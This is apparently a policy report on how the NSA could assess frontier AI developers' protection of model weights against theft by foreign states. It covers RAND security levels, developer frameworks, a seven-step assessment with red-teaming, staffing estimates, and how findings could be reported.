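Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 is the lowest level that addresses the attackers NSA is most concerned about. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. A leading state can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but it reserves its best people and tools for a handful of targets. NSA may know better than the developer whether the developer is one of that handful.

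RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. An assessor therefore can't award SL4 just by checking off the listed measures. It would be better to test the developer's security against the attacker in RAND's definition of SL4, use the measures as a starting point, and ask the developer to justify any it has replaced.

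### More detailed work on SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, begins to define the top level more precisely. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its weights in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave, which an assessor could measure directly, would slow a thief even if every other defense failed. At one megabyte per second, for example, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days.

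The draft adds to SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, so assessors who know the catalog would find much of the draft familiar. But this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and better chips, so a developer could meet all of it and still fall short of SL5. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would approve its facilities, and an independent assessor could not accept that approval as proof. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

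RAND has since extended its approach to research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which sets out 44 ways to attack them and five separate levels of protection. An employee can reveal an important idea in a short conversation, so limits on large file transfers would not help much. NSA should therefore first decide whether it is assessing only the weights or the developer's research as well.

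### What developers promise

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One aim, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), was to protect model weights from theft. But the company's policy at the time excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted it from the scope of ASL-3 security. A company can reasonably start with attackers who are easier to stop, but an NSA team would be most interested in the state-sponsored programs Anthropic excluded.

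The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry. It recommends about the same level for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

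The recommendations would not require developers to defend their weights against actors already bound by a credible safety regime. This exclusion has little practical effect unless such a regime comes to include the states most likely to steal the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5, one level above Anthropic's recommendation. But Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched its planned ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

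OpenAI's promises are in two documents. Under one of them, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so an assessor should record which version it is using.

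OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about weights. The company says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multifactor authentication, multi-person approval, and detailed logs. RAND introduces similar measures between SL1 and SL3. OpenAI says its list is incomplete, so the similarity doesn't place the company at SL3 or below. OpenAI also aligns its security program with ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, but a company can meet it without showing that it could stop a foreign intelligence service.

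Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's scale. It recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. Its highest recommendation, SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, did not call for protection against top-priority state operations.

### What the government's standards cover

NSA could assess developers against its own guidance, but little of it would work well as a standard. It is unclear whether the agency has issued the guidance on theft by foreign states that section 6601 requires. The AI Security Center's public information sheets are mostly advice. In one from April 2024, the center advises organizations that run other companies' AI systems to isolate the stored weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how much isolation is enough or against whom. An assessor could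 test compliance with a rule that no more than 20 people may read the weights, but not with an instruction to isolate them as far as feasible.

The Defense Department has a much more testable standard for its contractors. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks how they protect certain government information on their own networks. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *CMMC for AI?*, published by Mondaq, that the department had finalized the program in autumn 2025 and was expected to apply it to the entire defense industrial base.

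CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess their own protection of basic contract information. Level 2 covers more sensitive unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Some contractors may again assess themselves, while others must hire an accredited private assessor. At Level 3, a team from the Defense Contract Management Agency checks additional requirements meant to protect against advanced attackers. NSA performs none of these assessments.

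A CMMC certificate covers only the systems that hold or protect the government's information. Contractors often keep this set of systems small to save money, so a developer could pass without anyone examining its training cluster. Model weights also need different protection from government documents. A spy can photograph a ten-page contract document, but weights are too large to photograph, and thousands of machines use them constantly. Limits on outgoing data are therefore more useful for weights than for documents, and searching visitors for cameras is less useful. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes CMMC Level 3 as only one of dozens of measures.

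US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of Public Law 119-60, requires the Secretary to go further and develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework explicitly covers model weights and the risk of theft. The Secretary must prioritize the most capable systems, and the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. As far as feasible, the framework should build on NIST's standards and existing programs such as CMMC. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

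This framework could become the first binding federal standard for how a frontier developer protects its weights. It covers only AI that the department acquires and the components used to develop it. If the department buys one model while the developer trains a much better one, the developer could argue that the framework does not cover the new weights until the department buys that model too. The Secretary must also weigh security against slowing AI development. Congress did not name the NSA as the assessor or set a deadline for the framework.

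The Secretary had to send Congress a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether he did, or how much of the framework the department has written.

| Yardstick | Attacker | What it protects | Could an assessor use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Model weights | Yes, after agreeing on exact pass marks |
| The SL5 draft | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Weights, research, and models' inputs and outputs | Partly, because it omits many necessary measures |
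| NSA's 2024 advice | No set level | AI systems that organizations run | Only as a list of topics to cover |
| CMMC Level 3 | Advanced attackers | Sensitive government information held by contractors | Yes, but not for weights outside its scope |
| Section 1513 | Highly capable attackers | AI that the Defense Department acquires, including weights | Not until the department writes the requirements |

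SL4 is the best choice for a first assessment because it specifies the right kind of attacker and both Anthropic and Google have used it in their recommendations. NSA could add precise tests from NIST's catalog and the SL5 draft. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar mixture for a mandatory system, combining specific measures with required outcomes and goals for stopping state attackers. Both are needed because a developer could pass a test of measures alone despite an obvious gap, and the developer and NSA might never agree on whether it had passed a test of outcomes alone.

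### The procedure

An assessor also has to decide how much of the developer's account to accept without checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These levels measure confidence in the audit, while RAND's measure the strength of the defenses, so a developer might have SL4 defenses that nobody outside the company has checked thoroughly.

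An NSA assessment could proceed in seven steps.

1. **Fix the claim and the attacker.** The two sides write down what the defenses should prevent, such as a leading intelligence agency copying a complete set of weights. They also agree on what would count as failure, before anyone sees the results.
2. **Map every copy of the weights.** RAND distinguishes five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through the developer's service, and machines run by another organization. There will also be backups and partly trained versions. Examiners can look for copies missing from the developer's list by searching for very large files.
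3. **Review the design and the logs.** Examiners trace who and what can read each copy, including automated programs and the cloud provider's administrators. They then check whether the logs match the design. Clean logs are only mild reassurance, since RAND notes that advanced attackers usually go undetected for years.
4. **Interview staff.** Examiners speak separately to researchers, system administrators and guards. Asking how someone would get hold of the weights to fix an urgent fault on a Sunday night may reveal a shortcut that isn't in any document.
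5. **Test individual controls.** An examiner asks for access without the right approval, connects an unauthorized device, or sends a large dummy file out of the network. Each test has an expected result, such as an alarm within five minutes.
6. **Run a red team toward an agreed goal.** The team imitates the chosen attacker and tries to reach the weights within the limits to which the developer has consented. For SL3, RAND already calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and tests of insider threats. For SL4, it adds experience with intelligence agencies.
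7. **Retest after repairs.** The team repeats the successful attack and then tries close variations, because a developer may block one route without fixing the underlying weakness.

The order matters. If the red team goes first, it may spend two months attacking the main cluster before someone finds an unprotected backup.

Developers also change their systems frequently. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. A new data center or a new way of sharing weights with a cloud provider would justify repeating part of the assessment.

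### An example from OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's claim that it uses multi-party approval to protect unreleased weights is a good test case. OpenAI gives it as an example of an access control but doesn't specify in that description how many people must approve an action or which actions need approval. NSA and OpenAI would first have to agree on a more precise version, such as that nobody can copy a complete set of unreleased weights out of protected storage unless a second person has approved it.

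Examiners would start with the access settings for every copy on the map. If 40 people can request an export and eight can approve one, examiners would check that nobody can approve their own request, including by using a second account. Then they would list the large transfers in the network's records and look for a matching approval for each. Starting from the approvals would miss any transfer that bypassed the approval system.

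The following evidence would support the claim:

- Every large transfer of weights in the past year has an earlier approval from a second person.
- The system refuses an examiner's unapproved request and alerts the security team.
- Changing the approval rule also takes two people.
- Automated programs that read the weights run only code that a second person has reviewed, and they can't send a full copy elsewhere.

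A single clear exception would refute the claim. For instance, an administrator might be able to turn the rule off alone, or a backup program might copy the weights every night to a system without the rule. An engineer might also be able to change the software that runs the model so that it sends the weights out in small pieces. These are common kinds of weakness, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has any of them.

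Some evidence would be harder to interpret. If approvers accepted all 600 requests in a year, most within ten seconds, the claim that requests require approval would be true, but the control would provide little protection. Examiners could submit a few suspicious requests to see whether approvers question them.

Even strong support for the claim would not establish SL4, because a foreign intelligence service could break into the computers of both the requester and the approver, or recruit one of them and deceive the other. To judge the defense against that attacker, the team would have to find out whether one flaw could compromise both people's computers and whether anyone would notice the file leaving.

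### Why a failed attack proves little

A red team that steals the decoy weights has shown that the defenses can fail, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret. The team may have been unlucky, short of time or less skilled than a real attacker.

One failed attempt proves little. If each attempt had the same probability *p* of success, regardless of the results of the others, the probability that *n* attempts would all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below *p*, the team needs enough failures, with no successes, to make this probability 5 percent or less. This gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

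| To show that the success rate is below | Independent failed attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

After a single failed attempt, the team can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below 95 percent. If each attempt takes two months, 29 attempts in a row would take almost five years, and the developer would have rebuilt much of its network by then.

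A low success rate per attack may not be enough either because, as RAND points out, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If a developer faces 50 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is about 39 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, so the evidence is usually weaker than it appears from these numbers. A red team tends to use the same people and tools each time, so if it misses a flaw once, it will probably miss it again. Suppose the only route to the weights is through a secret flaw in a network device's software. A team that doesn't know about the flaw could fail 59 times, which corresponds to a success rate below 5 percent in the table, even though an intelligence service that knows about it might succeed on its first try.

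The developer also repairs what the team finds, and its guards become more alert as the attempts continue. This is good for security, but it means that later attempts test a different system from the first. The team also works under rules that forbid blackmail and burglary of employees' homes, which a foreign service might be willing to try.

NSA can learn more from each attempt by giving the team some access at the start. The team can begin with a working account and test the defenses behind it, rather than spend six weeks trying to steal an engineer's password. It can then start again from inside the training cluster, as if it had already passed the next layer. The examiners should record how far the team got each time, what stopped it, and whether anyone noticed. An alarm that caught the team within ten minutes is better evidence of security than an attack that failed because a program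 crashed.

Testing the layers separately also helps to check whether they are independent, as RAND's higher levels require. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting through each of four independent layers, the chance of getting through all four is 0.16 percent. But if one administrator's account can switch off all four, the chance of theft is at least as high as the chance that an attacker takes over that account.

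## Staffing an assessment team

To carry out the seven-step procedure, NSA would need a team that can attack a network as a foreign intelligence service would, understand how a training cluster works, question employees and inspect a building. The agency has people with some of these skills, but it has not published how many work in the two centers. Since 2025 it has lost staff, changed leaders and begun to reorganize.

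### The skills the work needs

Few people have more than one or two of the necessary skills, so the team has to be a mixture of specialists.

| Skill | What examiners would use it for | Public evidence that NSA has it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking as a leading state would | Planning and running the red team | Strong: its elite hacking unit breaks into the hardest foreign targets |
| Cloud and hardware security | Checking cloud administrators' access, chips and network devices | Fair: it oversees product evaluations and has examined a device that hackers were targeting |
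| AI training infrastructure | Finding every copy of the weights and tracing which programs can read it | Weak: it uses commercial models and claims long experience with AI |
| Insider threats | Interviewing staff and working out what one dishonest employee could do | Fair: it guards its own secrets, though Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of them in 2013 |
| Physical security | Inspecting data centers, visitor records and the disposal of drives | Fair: it protects its own sites, but its published services do not include inspecting a company's |

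The biggest gap is in AI training infrastructure. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page claims "decades-long" expertise in the field but doesn't describe what the center's staff have worked on. Using a finished model, as NSA does with Mythos, is much simpler than training one across thousands of linked chips, with software that saves a copy of the weights every few hours. NSA may also have had little chance to practice. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reported that the White House had approved about $9 billion to speed up the spy agencies' adoption of AI, but that a shortage of advanced chips had limited their use of the best models on classified systems.

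Breaking into networks is also a different skill from running a secure one. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes an outside accounting firm's review of NSA's own information security program. The firm made 13 findings and concluded that the program was not effective as of 31 May 2025, because managers had not enforced security rules consistently. This doesn't disqualify NSA's specialists, who mostly don't run its office systems, but a developer could fairly ask where the agency would store findings about how to steal the developer's weights.

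### What is known about the centers' size

No figures for either center's staff or budget are public. NSA's total workforce doesn't help in estimating them, and that total is itself uncertain because the agency classifies it. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Washington Post report in Spanish, puts it at more than 30,000. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) cites a 2024 document on the State of Maryland's website that gives about 39,000.

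Older figures don't help either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016) reported that NSA's defensive directorate had about 3,000 people, but that was almost five years before the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center opened, and NSA was about to merge the directorate with its much larger spying arm.

Darren Turner, NSA's executive director, said in May 2026 that the Collaboration Center was working with 1,900 private entities, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. That is more than twice the roughly 850 partners it had in its fourth year. If the staff has not grown as fast, each partner now gets less attention, but the extra partners may mostly be small contractors that use automated services.

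NSA's budget is secret, and the wider totals are too broad to be useful. MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department planned to spend nearly $20.5 billion on cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2027, up from about $15.1 billion the year before. That includes everything from securing the department's own networks to attacking other countries'. The inspector general might eventually provide more detail, but none of the 14 audits, inspections and evaluations in the 2025 report mentions either center.

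### The 2025 cuts and the new leaders

In May 2025, the administration told NSA to cut 8 percent of its civilian workforce, or 1,500 to 2,000 positions. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported that the order covered offensive and defensive cyber operators as well as administrative staff. By December, about 2,000 people had left or agreed to leave. Some were dismissed, while others chose to leave or took deferred resignation, which let them stop working but stay on the payroll for a time.

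NSA has not said how many of them came from the two centers. Their seniority may matter more than their number. One source told The Record that the agency had focused on senior staff near the end of their careers in order to keep recent hires, and another repeated a rumor that about 100 senior executives were leaving. That approach makes sense for an agency planning for the next 20 years, but it is bad for an assessment team. A junior examiner can check a list of access settings, but it takes experience to notice that an engineer's account of an emergency procedure is implausible.

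Borrowing staff from the rest of the department has become harder too. More than 60,000 defense civilians, about 7.6 percent, had left by September 2025, according to Defense One's *More than 60K defense civilians have left under Hegseth* (2025). The Government Accountability Office concluded in *DOD Civilians* that parts of the department may not have done the analysis required for such reductions. The department may therefore not have checked which rare skills it was losing.

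NSA's leadership was unsettled for most of that year. President Trump dismissed General Haugh in April 2025, and the agency had an acting director until the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd in March 2026. In The Record's *New names surface for NSA director, other top jobs at spy agency*, sources said that the acting deputy director had filed her retirement papers and that the man chosen for the permanent job had not yet started.

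The NSA has since filled the cybersecurity posts. David Imbordino and Holly Baroody, who had led the Cybersecurity Directorate in acting roles since about January 2026, became its permanent chief and deputy in June. Bruce Jones, a longtime NSA technical and operational leader, became the Collaboration Center's third known chief in about five years, after Adamski and Walter. A developer that had built trust with Walter's team would have had to rebuild at least some of it.

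### Where the AI Security Center falls in the reorganization

In early September 2026, Rudd told NSA staff that he would create five mission organizations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Each would have a mission director with the effective authority of a deputy NSA director. He planned to start in mid-October and have all five fully operational by mid-January 2027.

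The AI Security Center's place in the reorganized NSA is unclear. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the new organizations would replace the existing directorates but that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was undecided. The Washington Post's sources did not know whether the new organizations would replace the old divisions or be placed above them. In mid-November, about a month after the reorganization's planned start, NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center as part of the Collaboration Center, but agencies often update their websites late.

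Congress put the AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center by law, so it will presumably go wherever the Collaboration Center goes. The cybersecurity organization is the natural place for it. The center would stay close to the people who defend networks, and developers might trust that organization more easily than an AI organization whose staff also want to use the developers' models for spying. In 2016, some of NSA's network defenders similarly feared that companies would stop working with them if they seemed to be part of the spying arm. But the AI organization could offer better access to people who understand models, whom an assessment team would be short of.

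In either case, the best attackers will work outside the AI Security Center. Rudd has revived Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit whose name NSA dropped in 2016, and plans to put it under global intelligence with a significantly larger budget. To borrow its operators, the Center would have to persuade another mission director to lend scarce staff for work that produces no foreign intelligence.

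The timetable is another reason not to expect much soon. In The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, a former official said Rudd had admitted that NSA did not know how it would carry out the plan and would "rush into reversible decisions." NSA gave itself two years for its 2016 reorganization, which the same official considers unfinished, and it abandoned a later one, EVO25. An assessment team set up this winter might have to change managers within months.

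### How many people it would take

The number of full-time staff NSA needs is the person-weeks of assessment work per year divided by the weeks each person works per year. For illustration, assume NSA assesses six developers once a year, with ten people spending eight weeks on each, for a total of 480 person-weeks. If we also assume each person works 44 weeks a year, NSA would need about 11 full-time staff.

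| Scenario | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers, six people, six weeks | 216 | 5 |
| Six developers, ten people, eight weeks | 480 | 11 |
| The same, plus three weeks of preparation and three of retesting | 840 | 19 |
| The same 14 weeks, but with ten developers | 1,400 | 32 |
| Six developers, with six examiners for 14 weeks and four red-team members for 26 | 1,128 | 26 |
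| Four people stationed permanently at each of six developers | 1,056 | 24 |

Eight weeks is probably too short, because it leaves little time for preparation or for retesting after repairs. A red team that imitates a patient state also needs longer. In 2023, a CISA red team playing a foreign state worked undetected in part of a civilian federal agency's network for about five months. A team limited to eight weeks could not have learned how long the agency would take to notice. This is only one exercise, but it makes the 26-person scenario look more realistic than the 11-person one.

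The averages also don't account for scheduling. Six assessments of 14 weeks each add up to 84 weeks, so NSA would sometimes have to run two at once. That would take 20 people, not counting cover for leave, and they are not interchangeable. If the only hardware specialist is at one developer, the other assessment has to wait. Stationing people permanently creates a similar problem, because four people who each work 44 weeks a year can't fill four seats for 52. Keeping every seat filled would take about 28 people instead of 24.

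A reasonable planning figure is therefore about 24 people, not counting lawyers and managers. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the program would cost just under $10 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of the department's planned cyber spending. Staffing would be a bigger obstacle than money. Even with more than 30,000 employees, the agency would have trouble finding 24 who have the right skills and aren't needed elsewhere.

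### Where the rest could come from

NSA's own operators are the obvious choice for the red team because they know from experience how a state breaks into a well-defended network, but they could not freely use their best tools. If a developer's monitoring recorded an operator using a secret software flaw, NSA might have to stop using that flaw abroad. The operators would therefore be more valuable for planning attacks and judging how far a real intelligence service would get than for demonstrating every step. Six-month loans would let them take part in two assessments.

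Military red teams already imitate foreign hackers on the Defense Department's networks. Their members have clearances and are used to working under strict rules, but most know military systems better than AI clusters. It would also have to be clear who directs them and who pays. General Rudd leads both NSA and US Cyber Command, and in 2024 NSA's inspector general found that controls were not always in place to keep the two organizations' resources properly separate (NSA Office of the Inspector General, *NSA OIG Releases Unclassified Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2024). A developer that had agreed to an NSA assessment might not expect Cyber Command's hackers to be on its network.

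The Energy Department's national laboratories are the best place to look for the missing infrastructure skills. They run some of the world's largest supercomputers, which resemble training clusters in many ways. The laboratories that work on nuclear weapons also know a lot about guarding buildings and vetting staff. NSA already invites the laboratories to work with the AI Security Center. A laboratory that also does research with a developer should have to disclose this, and its staff should not assess that developer.

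Federally funded research centers, which Liu proposed for testing models, could supply engineers and keep records from one year to the next. Cleared contractors could start sooner, because they already have staff and NSA knows how to buy their services. But a firm that assesses a developer may want to sell it security work the next year. NSA could forbid such sales in the contract for two years, though some of the best firms would then decline.

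Two other sources of staff look less promising. CISA has relevant red-team experience, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that its 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions, leaving it with 2,865 employees. The private assessors who check defense contractors under CMMC may have time to spare, because the Pentagon suspended the third-party assessment requirements due to take effect on 10 November 2026 and began a review of the program, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. These assessors could check access settings and records, but they usually compare a company with a list of requirements, and few will have tested security by acting as a spy would.

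A mixed team would work best. For instance, ten of the 24 could be permanent NSA staff, six could be operators on loan from elsewhere in the agency, and eight could come from the laboratories and research centers. The permanent staff would lead each assessment and write the findings, so that the team retains the experience when the borrowed staff leave.

### Pay, clearances and later jobs

The developers are NSA's main competitors for these people. Federal pay rules limit most senior civilian specialists to a little under $200,000 a year, while frontier developers have advertised base salaries of more than $300,000 for experienced security engineers, plus company stock. NSA attracts some people with work that is illegal anywhere else, but examining a company's access settings is not that kind of work. A former official told The Washington Post that NSA was already "begging people to come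 back, especially leaders."

Even modest losses would hurt a small team. Kommersant's *Американская разведслужба станет интеллектуальнее*, a Russian newspaper article, reports that 8 to 9 percent of NSA's technical elite left each year in 2016–2018, after the previous reorganization, but it doesn't name a source for the figure. At that rate, a team of 24 would lose about two people a year. If both were AI infrastructure specialists, NSA might have to stop the assessments until it had replaced them.

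Replacing them can be slow because a new top-secret clearance often takes many months. Clearances are also normally limited to US citizens, which excludes many engineers who have built training clusters. NSA could reduce the problem by dividing the team. A small cleared group would use secret intelligence to decide what the red team should imitate, and a larger group without access to that intelligence would review designs and logs at the developer's offices. The developer would still have to vet the second group, since its members would learn where the weights are stored.

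An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Nakasone's move from NSA to OpenAI's board shows how easily an official can move to a developer, though he did not assess OpenAI and there is no sign that he did anything improper. Federal law already forbids officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also permanently bars them from representing a company before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. It does not generally stop them from joining the company and advising it behind the scenes, where their knowledge of NSA's test methods would be most useful.

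NSA could ask examiners to agree not to work for any developer they had assessed in the past year. A ban on working for any of the six developers would be safer in theory, but few specialists would take a government salary if the job also shut them out of the best-paid work in their field. The agency should be equally careful with people it hires from developers. A former Anthropic engineer who still owns shares in the company should not assess Anthropic or OpenAI, since a bad result for OpenAI might help Anthropic win customers.

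Assessors stationed permanently at a developer spend every day with its staff, which increases the risk that they will come to see its shortcuts as normal. NSA could move them to a different developer every year, but with each move they would lose some of their detailed knowledge of the previous company, and the new one would worry about what they remembered.

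## Reporting the findings and making them count

Suppose an NSA team finds that a developer's backup program copies model weights every night to a server that 300 employees can access. The team could describe the problem in a two-page report, but deciding who should read it would be harder. The report would help the engineers who have to fix the server, but it would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

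### Who should see the finding

The developer's security team should already know about the server, because testers should report serious flaws the day they find them. Classification could still keep the full report from the people who need it, since most of the engineers making the repairs probably have no security clearance. Under long-standing rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The developer's own records would stay unclassified, but NSA could classify a report its staff wrote about them.

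NSA could avoid this by writing two documents. One would be a confidential but unclassified repair list of the servers, accounts and settings to change. The other would be a classified annex covering which foreign intelligence services use this kind of route and how NSA knows. An executive with a clearance could read the annex to judge how urgent the repairs are, and the engineers could make them without seeing it.

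Other agencies mostly need less detail. The FBI needs specifics if the team finds a real intruder. A defense agency that buys the model needs to know whether the developer met the standard, but not how to reach the backup server. The NSA and the developer should agree on the list of recipients before the work starts.

Reporting to Congress is harder. The intelligence committees oversee NSA and could ask for the classified version, but every extra copy of a document on how to steal a model is a risk. An annual summary of how many developers were assessed, how many met the standard and how long repairs took would usually be enough. But there are only about six frontier developers, so readers could probably work out which had failed. Lawmakers may soon press for more, because Democrats will control both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)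 says they seem eager to use their majorities for oversight.

The public needs the least detail, but a developer's customers can't use a finding that is entirely secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published thresholds, such as encryption bit lengths, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She was writing about model testing, but the same approach would suit a security assessment. NSA could publish the attacker it assumed and the standard it applied without revealing how its red team works.

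### A short public statement

The example below shows what NSA could tell outsiders about an invented company. It is a suggestion, not an NSA form.

| Item | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | NSA examined all copies of Model A's weights at the company's own data centers. It did not examine the copies at the company's cloud provider. |
| Date | The work ran from 11 January to 23 April 2027. The finding expires after a year, or sooner if the company opens another data center. |
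| Attacker assumed | A leading foreign intelligence service carrying out a standard operation, not one of its few top priorities. |
| Standard | RAND's SL4, with pass marks that NSA and the company fixed before the work began and have published. |
| Evidence | Non-public logs and designs, 40 interviews, and two red-team attempts that started from an employee's account. The red team used no secret software flaws. |
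| Result | The defenses NSA examined did not meet the standard. NSA makes no finding on the copies at the cloud provider. |
| Unresolved weaknesses | One serious and four minor weaknesses remain. The company has agreed to fix the serious one by 30 June, and NSA will test it again in July. |
| Interests | NSA uses the company's models. No examiner owns shares in the company or its competitors. |

The row on unresolved weaknesses gives their number, severity and repair date, but not their nature. A bank that relies on the model could then tell a company with one open problem from one with 20, and a thief would learn little. The row on scope gives a thief a small hint, since it identifies copies that nobody has tested. Omitting the row would be worse, because readers would assume that the finding covered the whole model.

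The row on evidence matters because, as Brundage and colleagues found, even the best current audits rely heavily on information from the company. The statement should make clear whether NSA saw the logs or only heard about them.

A developer that volunteers for an assessment may refuse to let NSA publish a bad result. But if NSA published only good results, readers would suspect every developer without a published result, including those NSA had never assessed. As a fair compromise, NSA could give the developer 90 days to make repairs, then test them and publish the result, good or bad. The developer would have to agree to this before the assessment, since a company that already knows it has failed has a strong reason to refuse.

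### NSA's conflicts of interest

NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos and wants access to every developer's models. An agency that relies on a supplier may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses that supplier. A developer that is slow to hand over a model might also fear a harsh assessment. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but a customer reading the statement couldn't rule out either one.

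The conflict over software flaws is more serious. NSA's defensive staff want companies to fix flaws, while its hackers sometimes want to use the same flaws abroad. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

The process begins when an agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to a secretariat, which NSA runs, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. Representatives of the intelligence, defense, law enforcement and civilian agencies then weigh the risk to users of the product against the flaw's value for spying or police work. They also consider effects on companies and on relations with other countries. They can tell the vendor about the flaw, keep it secret or choose something in between, such as advising certain organizations on how to protect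 themselves without explaining the flaw.

Whether the process would cover a weakness found at a developer depends on the kind of weakness.

- A bad setting, such as the backup server that 300 people can open, falls outside it. The charter excludes poor configuration, and nobody but the developer could fix the setting.
- A new flaw in a commercial product, such as the software that separates customers in a cloud, would normally fall within it. Thousands of other companies may use the product, and foreign governments may use it too.
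- A new flaw in software that the developer wrote for itself could probably enter the process as well. But the only vendor to inform is the developer, which invited NSA in to find such flaws.

The second case creates the conflict, because NSA could find a flaw while working for a developer, submit it to the process and end up keeping it secret from that developer. The charter also has an exception for flaws subject to agreements with partners or to sensitive operations. An assessment agreement might count as a partner agreement, so NSA and the developer should not rely on the process to protect the developer. They should agree in writing that the developer will hear about every flaw the team finds on its systems, and that the developer may tell the vendor.

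That would not cover flaws NSA knew about beforehand. Suppose NSA has kept secret for three years a flaw in a network device that the developer uses to protect its training cluster. If NSA reports that the defenses met the standard, it will mislead anyone who reads the report. If it refuses to report without giving a reason, the developer may guess that something is wrong with one of its products. NSA could use the middle option and advise the developer to put a second device from another manufacturer in front of the first. At the least, it should never issue a good result while it knows of a flaw that would defeat the defenses.

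### What NSA knows that others don't

The best reply to these objections is that few others know as much about the attackers as NSA does. It may know which developer a foreign service is interested in this month and which tools that service used in its last break-in. A private firm can hire former NSA staff, but their knowledge soon goes out of date and they are not allowed to reveal secrets. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported a similar point about model testing from Representative Josh Gottheimer, who said that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

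Private assessors also have conflicts of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The article covers a panel that advised California's governor and recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. NSA doesn't need a developer's fees, so it would face less of this pressure.

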